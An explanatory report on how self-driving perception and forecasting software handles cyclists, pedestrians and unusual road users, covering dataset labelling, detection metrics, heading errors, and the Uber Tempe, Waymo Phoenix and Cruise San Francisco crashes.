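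Before a detector can learn to recognise a stopped cyclist, annotators have to decide how to label one. They draw a box round each object in a recording and give it a class, but the rules vary between datasets.

The nuScenes dataset labels a bicycle as "bicycle" whether or not anyone is on it. It records whether there is a rider as an attribute, which Supervisely's documentation defines as a property that can change while the category stays the same. The dataset also has a class for bicycle racks, but *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) leaves racks out of the detection task.

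Waymo's Open Dataset labels objects in two ways. Its 3D boxes cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but have no class for a bicycle without a rider. Its camera images, in which annotators assign a class to each pixel, have separate classes for "bicycle" and "cyclist". KITTI, an older benchmark, resembles Waymo's 3D boxes in this respect, as *STD* reports KITTI results only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

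View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, has more detailed labels. According to *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023), its classes include unused bicycles and bicycle racks, and its annotators can mark an object as stopped, moving, parked, pushed or sitting.

The table applies each set of rules to three cases: a woman sitting on her bicycle at a red light, a bicycle locked to a stand, and a man pushing a bicycle along the kerb. The last column is partly inference, because a list of classes doesn't show how annotators label a person holding a bicycle.

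| Dataset | Woman waiting on her bicycle | Locked bicycle | Man pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 3D boxes | Cyclist | No class | Probably a pedestrian; no class for the bicycle |
| Waymo, camera pixels | Cyclist | Bicycle | Probably a pedestrian and a bicycle |
| nuScenes | Bicycle with a rider | Bicycle without a rider | Probably a pedestrian and a bicycle without a rider |
| View-of-Delft | Marked as stopped | Unused bicycle | Marked as pushed |
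| RadarScenes | Static | Static | A moving class, such as pedestrian or bicycle |

The woman at the light counts as a cyclist, a bicycle or part of the background, depending on the dataset. A detector that follows one dataset's rules perfectly would therefore be marked wrong under another's. For example, a "cyclist" box around the locked bicycle is a false alarm under Waymo's rules, while in nuScenes a "bicycle" box around it is correct and the detector can only get the attribute wrong.

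The choice of labeling rules also affects which mistakes a detector is likely to make. Under Waymo's box rules, it has to learn to ignore bicycles without riders. This works for planning because a locked bicycle won't ride off. But if a van hides a waiting rider's upper body, leaving mostly the bicycle visible, the detector may report nothing. Under the nuScenes rules, it is more likely to report a bicycle with the wrong attribute, so the planner still receives information that something is there.

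When a cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle, a fixed list of classes also forces the software to change the person's class while continuing to track them as the same person. Uber's software had a related problem in Tempe, where its classification kept changing among vehicle, other and bicycle.

### How rare are these examples?

Cyclists are also scarce in many datasets. RadarScenes contains 268 individual bicycles and 3,439 cars, or about 13 cars for every bicycle. Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues training data, lists 8,075 cycles with a rider and 28,036 without in nuImages, a set of still images that accompanies nuScenes. These counts may include motorcycles. The same images contain about 305,000 vehicles labelled as moving, stopped or parked, almost 40 for every ridden cycle.

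A neural network learns by reducing its average error over the training examples, so a rare kind of object has little influence unless developers give it extra weight. If one ridden cycle in ten were standing still, nuImages would have about 800 examples of stopped cyclists. The true number can't be determined from its labels, which record whether a vehicle is moving or stopped but only whether a cycle has a rider. In nuScenes, researchers could estimate a cycle's speed from the positions of its successive bounding boxes. RadarScenes has no labelled examples of stopped cyclists, even if its sensors recorded some.

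The shortage of cyclist examples partly reflects where and how a team collects its data. The training set for *CNN based Road User Detection using the 3D Radar Cube* has 15,290 cyclist examples and 9,362 car examples, though the same person can appear in many frames. Its labels came from an automatic detector run on the camera images. The detector sometimes labelled cyclists as pedestrians, which makes the larger number of cyclists less useful.

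### What detection scores leave out

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as average precision. To calculate it, they rank the detections of one class by confidence and work down the list, recording the share of real objects found so far (recall) and the share of detections so far that are correct (precision). The score is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 100.

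*STD* gives scores for KITTI, which sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard according to how small or hidden they are in the image.

| Class | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 89.7 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Cyclist | 88.5 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| Pedestrian | 73.9 | 66.6 | 62.9 |

The detector scored almost as well on cyclists as on cars when the view was clear, but more than 11 points lower on cyclists in the hard cases. This fits the lidar measurements, since a bicycle has fewer lidar points than a car and its shape disappears sooner when some are lost. The scores date from 2019, and newer detectors do better, but bicycles still scored far below cars in the 2026 tracking tests by Osterburg and colleagues.

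None of these figures separates stopped cyclists from moving ones, and an average can hide poor detection of the stopped ones. Suppose a test set has 950 moving cyclists and 50 stopped ones. If the detectors raise no false alarms, average precision equals the share of cyclists found. Detector A finds 900 moving cyclists and no stopped ones, while detector B finds 855 moving and 45 stopped. Both score 90, but a car using detector A would miss every stopped cyclist.

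Reported accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct detection. *SenseBike Dataset* reports an average precision of 85% for cyclists, using recordings from a lidar mounted on a bicycle in Delft. It accepts any detection whose centre is within 1 m of the real one. That is a reasonable test of whether the detector found the cyclist, but a metre is more than half the length of a bicycle. At a junction, a metre can be the difference between a rider waiting behind the line and one who has started to cross.

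Test sets can also exclude the hardest cases. Cui, Cao and colleagues removed every frame with fewer than 40 points on the object, because their annotators couldn't place a box reliably enough to score a detector against it. But this rule starts to exclude bicycles at a much shorter distance than cars, so the remaining bicycles are closer and easier to recognise than those a self-driving car would encounter on the road.

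### Which way is a stopped cyclist facing?

A detector can recognise a stopped cyclist and still get her heading wrong by 180°. A bicycle's wheels are similar in size, and sparse lidar points may not show which end has the handlebars. The rider's body offers better clues, but lidar doesn't capture them well.

In *Cyclist Orientation Estimation Using LiDAR Data*, Chang, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested indoors how well lidar data can show which way a cyclist is facing. Twelve students took turns pedalling a fixed bicycle about 7 m from a 64-beam lidar, and the team turned the bicycle to eight angles. Their best network chose the right body angle 90% of the time, but it often confused a rider facing the sensor with one facing away because the resolution was too low to show the face. Cameras make this mistake less often in good light. The network judged head direction (left, straight or right)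 correctly only 63% of the time, which matters because cyclists usually look round before they turn.

These conditions were favourable because the riders were close and carried no bags, and the researchers had cut them out of the background by hand. Chang and colleagues suggest tracking a cyclist's path to tell whether she is approaching or moving away, but that doesn't work when she is stationary.

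A bicycle has to travel farther than the error in its measured position before its heading can be estimated from its path. If each position has a sideways error of about 5 cm, the difference between two positions has an error of about 7 cm. The typical error in the cyclist's direction of travel is then about 4° after she has ridden 1 m, but about 35° after 10 cm. If she hasn't moved, the apparent direction is random because it comes entirely from measurement error.

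In *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models*, Cui, Chou and colleagues at Uber (2020) tested their own method on nuScenes and found an average heading error of 2.2° for moving vehicles and 9.6° for all vehicles, including stationary ones. When they ignored the difference between front and back, the error for all vehicles fell to 1.7°. Most of the 9.6° must therefore come from a small number of vehicles judged to be facing backwards, which a rough calculation puts at 4 or 5% of the total. A bicycle returns fewer lidar points than a car, so the problem may well be worse for cyclists, but the study didn't test them.

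Some detectors can't tell front from back because of how developers train them. One common method has the network predict the sine and cosine of twice the heading angle θ. Turning an object round adds 180° to θ and 360° to 2θ, so

sin 2(θ + 180°) = sin 2θ and cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos 2θ.

A heading and its reverse give the same values, so the network gets no penalty for choosing the wrong one. Developers accept this because a large penalty for reversals can make the detector worse at finding objects. The Uber researchers trained their network to predict the full heading and the probability that it was reversed, so the forecasting software could account for that uncertainty.

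Average precision doesn't penalize a reversed box, because the box occupies the same space as a correct one. In the Uber tests, the method based on doubled angles had an average precision of 60.8, level with the best. On a measure that also counts heading, it scored 40.7, while the researchers' own method scored 57.9.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a score that accounts for the time a detector takes to produce its output. With a delay of 0.2 s, a moving object's score drops from 0.75 to zero if its heading is reversed. For an almost stationary object, the score stays at 1.0 whichever way the predicted box faces, and a reversal affects it only with a delay of one second. Even this stricter test can therefore miss a stopped cyclist's wrong heading until the cyclist sets off.

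Tracking software can make up for some of the missing information. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a tracker that uses an object's direction of travel to estimate its heading only above a minimum speed. At lower speeds, it stays closer to the detector's estimate, smoothed over time, and limits how quickly the heading can turn. It can also correct earlier headings once the object moves. This is useful for studying a recording, but a car approaching a waiting cyclist has to respond before the cyclist moves.

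## How did Uber's test car come to treat a woman walking a bicycle as a static object?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. Although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. The Google car in Austin had made the opposite error, which is much less dangerous, when it kept stopping for a cyclist who was hardly moving.

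There is far more evidence about this crash than about the Austin encounter, because Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, with an operator at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 m ahead and 3 m from the kerb of the median, the strip between the two directions of traffic. She was walking from the car's left to its right. She had yet to cross the rest of a widening section for left turns, the left through lane and then the car's own lane. The table follows the NTSB's published log.

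| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Carried on at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | Carried on |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | Carried on |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane | Planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction |
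| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | No response to her |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency but held back braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had slowed by about 9 km/h before the impact because it was due to turn right at the junction.

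The software never predicted that she would walk across the road. Even 1.2 s before impact, it apparently treated her as a cyclist travelling along the lane in the car's path.

### How each change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the typical goal of that class of object and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that history in its predictions. It kept tracking Herzberg until the crash, but after each change it predicted her path as though it had just detected her.

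When lidar first detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, the software had only one position for her, so it couldn't determine her speed and predicted that she would stay still. It made the same prediction when it reclassified her as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds.

If the class then stayed the same for a few more readings, the software had a short history to use in its forecast. It also assigned bicycles, like vehicles, the usual goal of following the lane. The forecast therefore changed from "static" to "moving along the left lane", which was also wrong and still gave the car no reason to brake.

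The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other" and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

The woman's logged positions fit a steady walk across the road. The lane widths in the NTSB report put the near edge of the left through lane about 6 m from the median kerb. She was 3 m from the kerb 5.6 s before impact and had just entered that lane at 3.9 s, so she covered roughly 3 m in 1.7 s, or about 1.75 m/s, a brisk walk. The lane is 4.1 m wide, so at the same pace she would reach the car's lane 2.4 s later, 1.5 s before impact, which is when the log first places her partly in it. A straight line through her earlier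 positions would have predicted the conflict almost four seconds before impact.

However, keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. By 3.9 s the software had treated her as a vehicle for 0.3 s, during which she walked about half a metre sideways, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The published log doesn't show whether the history was too short to make her direction clear or the goal outweighed it.

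The static forecast also led the software, at 1.5 s, to plan to pass Herzberg on the right, although she was walking in that direction. Within 0.3 s she had moved about another half a metre and the plan no longer worked.

### Could the software recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks?

The NTSB report explains that Uber's software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing midblock. The software could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, so it must have been able to classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB report can be read that way, because it gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the system neither classified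 Herzberg as a pedestrian nor predicted her path.

More likely, the software had two separate faults. It misclassified Herzberg, and it had no provision for people who cross midblock. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which describes the second fault better than the first.

The investigators did not establish why the classification kept changing. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and datasets differ in how they label such people, but the report doesn't describe Uber's training data. Darkness may have made the cameras less useful. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, although people at the scene could see much farther than the video suggests.

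The system's first error was misclassifying the woman, which led to the errors in her estimated motion and predicted path. This did so much harm because Uber had designed the system to discard her movement history whenever her classification changed. A system that confused a pedestrian with a bicycle but kept that history would still have had evidence that something was crossing the road.

### Why the car held back its brakes

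Uber's one-second pause before hard braking, known as action suppression, began when the software detected an emergency. A situation counted as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either of Uber's limits for automatic braking. These limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and an increase in deceleration of 5 m/s² per second.

Uber had added the pause to guard against false alarms, and the software used it to check the danger and look for another path. The NTSB found that no alert sounded when the pause began. In Tempe the alert came a second later, 0.2 s before the impact. IEEE Spectrum, however, described the system as alerting the driver while it suppressed braking.

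If the danger remained after the pause, the software checked whether it could still prevent the collision by braking within its limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

If avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits at the start of the pause, it would usually require even harder braking a second later, because the car had kept moving towards the obstacle. The option to brake after the pause could therefore help only if the situation had improved, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. If the obstacle stayed in the way, the operator had to make the emergency stop under these rules.

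The NTSB accepted that a developer might have technical reasons to suppress a manoeuvre briefly, since a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected to combining that pause with software that didn't brake when a crash was unavoidable. False alarms may justify some caution, but they don't justify doing almost nothing after the software has checked the danger for a full second.

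Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the preliminary findings, as reported by Fortune (2018), this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two more specific reasons. The Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands.

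### Could the car have stopped in time?

The investigators put the car 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 s before the collision. Calculating its later distances from the recorded speeds, backwards from the impact, gives about 50 m at 2.6 s and 22 m at 1.2 s. Working forwards from 74 m gives about 48 m and 20 m. The log rounds times to a tenth of a second, during which the car covered 2 m, so the two results agree about as closely as the log allows.

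To find the stopping distance under Uber's limits, let v be the starting speed, a the maximum deceleration and j the maximum build-up. The deceleration reaches its maximum after t = a / j, which is 7 / 5 = 1.4 s. The car's movement until then is

distance during build-up = v × t − j × t³ / 6

speed after build-up = v − j × t² / 2.

From 20 m/s, the car covers 25.7 m during the build-up and still has a speed of 15.1 m/s. It then needs

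distance at full braking = (speed after build-up)² / (2 × a),

which is 15.1² / 14, or 16.3 m. The total is 42 m.

At 2.6 s before impact, the car had 48 to 50 m left. With a correct forecast then, it could have stopped 6 to 8 m short of Herzberg without exceeding its limits, so the software would not have treated the situation as an emergency or paused. The margin was small because the car covers 6 to 8 m in 0.3 to 0.4 s, and real brakes take a moment to respond. If the correct forecast had come only at 2.0 s, with about 38 m left, the software would have declared an emergency and waited for a second, after which the car could not have stopped in time.

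The car didn't have to stop completely to avoid Herzberg. At 1.75 m/s, she needed a little over a second to cross the width of a car, so arriving slightly later might have been enough. If the car had predicted her path earlier, it could have delayed its arrival with much gentler braking.

The next table shows the effect of braking at three moments when the software had a chance to respond. It uses the distances from the backwards calculation and assumes a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², with no pause and no brake delay. The last column uses the higher build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

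| Braking begins | Distance left | Result with a build-up of 5 m/s³ | Result with a build-up of 20 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | 50 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 1.5 s before impact | 28 m | Reaches her path at 48 km/h | Reaches her path at 22 km/h |
| 1.2 s before impact | 22 m | Reaches her path at 56 km/h | Reaches her path at 38 km/h |

An error of 2 m in the distance would change some of these speeds by several km/h, but not the overall pattern. If the car had started braking 1.2 s before the crash, without the pause but with the old limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. If the limit had also been raised, the car would have hit her at about 38 km/h, with little more than a third of the energy it had in the real crash.

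Two outside estimates based on the preliminary findings differ on what braking could have achieved in the final moments. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, an expert named Humphreys calculated that braking over the last 1.3 s could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph (69 to 39 km/h), which is close to the last figure in the table. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* concluded that an emergency stop would have ended within inches of Herzberg or barely touched her. That calculation assumed a speed of 38 mph, but the final log recorded about 43 mph. At the higher speed, the car would need about 28 m to stop instead of 22 m at the same rate of braking.

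The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Police tests at the site measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, the car would have needed about 21 m to stop from its speed 1.2 s before impact, assuming the brakes reached full force immediately. Even then, it might only just have stopped in time. The better opportunity to brake came more than a second earlier, when the software still predicted that she would stay still or move along the left lane.

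### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with changes to forecasting and braking. When the software reclassified an object, it now kept the object's earlier positions and used all of them to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

These two changes correct different faults. Keeping the history would have preserved the evidence of Herzberg's sideways movement each time the software reclassified her. The new goal would have helped only after the software recognised her as a pedestrian.

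*Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes a related weakness in some other trackers, which match detections only within one class and so can lose track of an object when its class is wrong. The paper's method first links detections regardless of class, then assigns the object the most frequent class in its history. In Tempe, this linking could have preserved Herzberg's path, but the method would not have identified her correctly because "pedestrian" never appeared in her history.

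Uber also removed action suppression gradually, first shortening the pause and checking the effect. The software could now brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe, and Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², the car would reach full braking in 0.35 s instead of 1.4 s, and its stopping distance from 20 m/s would fall from 42 to 32 m.

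The Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. This gave the car a second way to stop that did not depend on Uber's forecast.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the pause. This is weak evidence about how the change would affect false alarms at higher speeds, because the company was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). From that speed, a car with the new settings can stop in about 11 m, so fewer situations require a sudden decision. In Tempe, Uber had tested at up to 45 mph on several routes.

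### What the simulations showed

Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, a method called resimulation. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact. According to the final report, the car avoided the crash in the resimulation. The timing is plausible, since the car had about twice the distance it needed to stop.

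Uber ran the test itself, on an event whose outcome it already knew, and had six months after the crash to improve the version it tested. Software that braked for everyone near the road would also have passed, so a single success can't show how often the new software would brake for people who were only standing on a median.

The result also doesn't show which correction changed the outcome. The new version included changes Uber didn't list, and the company had planned some of its changes before the crash. If the software kept classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m onwards, the run barely tested whether it could preserve her history when her class changed. A more informative run would have forced the class to keep switching, as it did in the real crash, and checked whether the software still predicted that she would cross.

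Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle, to see how its factory system would have performed if Uber had left it on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before impact. In 17 versions, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h).

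Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the stated upper limit for the system's pedestrian function, when the braking would have started. But Volvo's findings are more credible because Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained a similar result on a closed track. In its test, the same model of car, travelling at the same speed, either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

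### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the software as the probable cause. She looked down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving and for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

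The investigators said three failures by Uber contributed to the crash: it assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and did too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

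Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for a software error. In autumn 2017, it went from two people in each test car to one, so nobody in the passenger seat could notice an operator looking at a phone. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber also trained its operators to watch for people crossing midblock, so it expected its cars to encounter them. Yet its software assigned these people no goal, and Uber ran it on a route that its cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

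Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls the conclusions "highly surprising". It objects that the investigators accept that people are poor at monitoring automation, yet name the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's decisions only as contributing factors. The objection to this ranking is reasonable, because Uber's braking design depended on the operator reacting within about a second. But the operator's inattention went beyond the gradual loss of vigilance that affects most people. She had a programme running on her phone against company rules, and Uber had dismissed other operators for using phones.

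The board's findings do not assign legal responsibility. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

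## What goes wrong when a road user is facing the wrong way, lying down or briefly hidden?

In Tempe, Uber's software had evidence that Herzberg was moving but discarded it. In three later collisions, robotaxis had also detected the vehicle or person beforehand. In Phoenix, a towed pickup pointed one way and travelled another. In San Francisco, a pedestrian ended up beneath a car, where its lidar could hardly reach her. The third collision happened after crossing traffic hid a police officer who had just signalled the car to stop. None of these three collisions is attributed to the object's class in the published accounts.

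### A pickup towed backwards at an angle

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a defect report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along the middle lane, which is meant for turning, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Both cars were travelling in the same direction as the pickup at a similar speed, and nobody was hurt.

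The pickup hung to one side because the wheels at its trailing end were turned. Wheels roll in the direction they point, so a towed vehicle settles at the angle that brings its trailing wheels parallel to the tow truck's path. In a steady tow, the angle of the body then equals the steering angle, and

sideways shift of the trailing end = length behind the hitch × sin(steering angle).

The filing gives no dimensions, so the ones here are illustrative. If 5 m of the pickup extends behind the hitch and the steering angle is 20°, the trailing end sits 1.7 m to the side. If the pickup is 2 m wide and the tow truck is in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, about 0.85 m of the pickup sticks out into the next lane.

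Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. This was a forecast error. The company doesn't say what path its software predicted, but a common assumption in vehicle forecasting shows how such an error can arise. Cars normally move along their own long axis, so a simple motion model gives

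sideways speed = speed × sin(angle between the vehicle's axis and the lane).

The leading end of the pickup was to the left of its trailing end. At 10 m/s and an angle of 20°, this model predicts that the pickup will move left at 3.4 m/s and leave the travel lane in a quarter of a second. The prediction is the same whether the software classifies the pickup as driving forwards or reversing, because the pickup would move along the same axis either way. A car relying on this prediction would keep going.

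The assumption is useful in ordinary traffic. A car that turns 3° towards the next lane at 10 m/s drifts towards it at about 0.5 m/s, and the drift can be predicted from the car's heading before its position has changed much. But in Phoenix, measuring the pickup's angle accurately could have made the forecast worse.

New readings wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because each forecast would have started from the same angle. The software could instead have compared its earlier forecasts with what happened next. In the example, a forecast made one second earlier would have put the pickup 3.4 m to the left of where it was. After several such misses, the software could give less weight to the heading and more to the direction of travel. It would still need the heading for slow vehicles, whose direction of travel is hard to measure, like that of a bicycle that has hardly moved.

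Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. The later recall covered 444 cars, all of which already had the new software. Silicon Republic reported it in *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck* (2024) on 14 February, though the published form is dated 16 February. Neither the form nor the company's post explains how the new software forecasts a towed vehicle's path, and the form lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

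Waymo calls this kind of encounter "exceptionally rare", which is plausible, since it requires a towed vehicle with its trailing wheels turned well to one side. But the second collision shows that even a rare scene can cause repeated crashes. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the next one that arrives. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

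### A pedestrian beneath a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, also hit her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) beneath it.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the technical cause, found that the car had detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact. Afterwards she was largely out of the lidar's view, and the software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to get out of the way of traffic.

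The software had misjudged the type of collision, a mistake it could make even if it labelled every pedestrian correctly. After a side collision, the other party is probably beside the car and the road ahead may be clear, but a pedestrian hit by the front of the car may be under the bumper, and any forward movement could injure her further.

When a car hits a person, the jolt does little to distinguish these cases. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h and carries her along loses only about 1 km/h to the impact. Hard braking slows the car by that much in about 0.04 s, so it can mask the jolt. The track is better evidence. If it placed a person directly in front of the car just before contact, and no sensor has detected her since, the software should assume she is still close by.

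A roof-mounted lidar may be unable to check, because the bonnet blocks its view of the ground just ahead. For an object lower than the bonnet,

hidden distance ahead of the bumper = b × (H − h) / (H − B) − b,

where H is the height of the lidar, B the height of the bonnet's front edge, b the distance from the lidar to that edge, and h the height of the object. Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road and 2 m behind the front edge of a bonnet 1 m high. A person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, is then completely hidden within 1.4 m of the bumper. Someone standing in the same place is visible from the waist up. Real robotaxis carry further sensors lower down to reduce such gaps, but the space under the car remains difficult to observe.

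Software can represent this by labelling each patch of space as occupied, free or unobserved. Without the third label, it has to treat a hidden person as absent. A patch counts as free only if a laser pulse has recently passed through it, so the space beneath a car would count as unobserved after a collision, and the planner could treat it as possibly occupied.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and changed it so that, after this kind of collision, the car would stay where it was instead of pulling over. This protects a person the sensors can't see, without the software having to work out where she is. The stopped car blocks a lane until someone attends to it, but that is much less harmful than driving over an injured person.

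Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in May 2025 after an electric-scooter rider collided with one of its cars in San Francisco and ended up injured on the ground beside it. Zoox said the car then began to move again but didn't touch the rider a second time. As in the Cruise case, the danger came from the car moving after the first contact.

The public learned about the dragging late. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff tried to show regulators a full video but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. Journalists saw only a version that ended just before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Anyone relying on that version would have blamed the Nissan driver and had no reason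 to look for a software error.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. It examined what Cruise had disclosed and left the safety of the cars to engineers, so Exponent's analysis is the better source for why the car moved. However, Exponent was also commissioned to investigate, and it relied on Cruise's own recordings.

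### People who are lying down, sitting or using a wheelchair

Detecting a person lying on the ground is hard even with a clear view. Many lidar detectors start from template boxes of a typical size for each class and learn to adjust them to fit each object. During training, a template usually counts as a match for a labelled person only if the two boxes overlap enough, often by about half of their combined volume.

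The table uses a pedestrian template 0.7 m square and 1.75 m high, centred on the person and standing on the road. It also shows how many lidar beams would cross the person at 40 m if neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart. All the figures are calculated from assumed body sizes, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't measure any particular detector's performance.

| Posture | Length × width × height | Overlap with the template | Beams at 40 m |
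|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.7 m | 59% | About 12 |
| In a wheelchair | 1.1 × 0.65 × 1.3 m | 49% | About 9 |
| Lying down | 1.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 m | 10% | About 2 |

The wheelchair user is a borderline match, while the person lying down hardly matches. Developers can add templates for other postures or use a detector without templates, but either kind needs enough examples to learn from.

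Few lidar beams reach a person lying on the ground, and the software may discard some of the points they produce. It often removes points close to the road surface to separate objects from the road. If it removes everything below 20 cm, only the top 10 cm of a body 30 cm high is left. At 40 m, there is then a good chance that no beam hits that part.

The faster a car is travelling, the farther away it must detect a person lying in the road. A car travelling at 40 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. At that distance, about six lidar beams would hit the person. At 72 km/h the same car needs about 39 m, and only about two beams would hit the person at that distance. Cameras can help, but they have difficulty detecting a person in dark clothes on an unlit road.

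A person lying in the lane is easy to forecast because they are unlikely to go anywhere in the next few seconds. Their class still matters because the planner has to decide whether the car may drive over a low object, as it would over a flattened cardboard box, or must stop for it. An "unknown" label is safe only if the planner stops for every unknown object in its path, which means it will also stop for rubbish. Developers could reduce needless stops by letting the car slow down while the object is still far away and decide after its sensors have collected more points.

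With a wheelchair user, forecasting movement may be the harder part. Some people push themselves backwards with their feet, so the chair faces one way and travels the other, like the pickup in Phoenix. If one of them is crossing the road, a forecast based on the way the chair faces would wrongly predict that she will return to the kerb she has just left. Her direction of travel is again the better basis for a forecast, once she has moved far enough for the software to measure it. The same problem arises when a cyclist walks a bicycle backwards out of a parking space.

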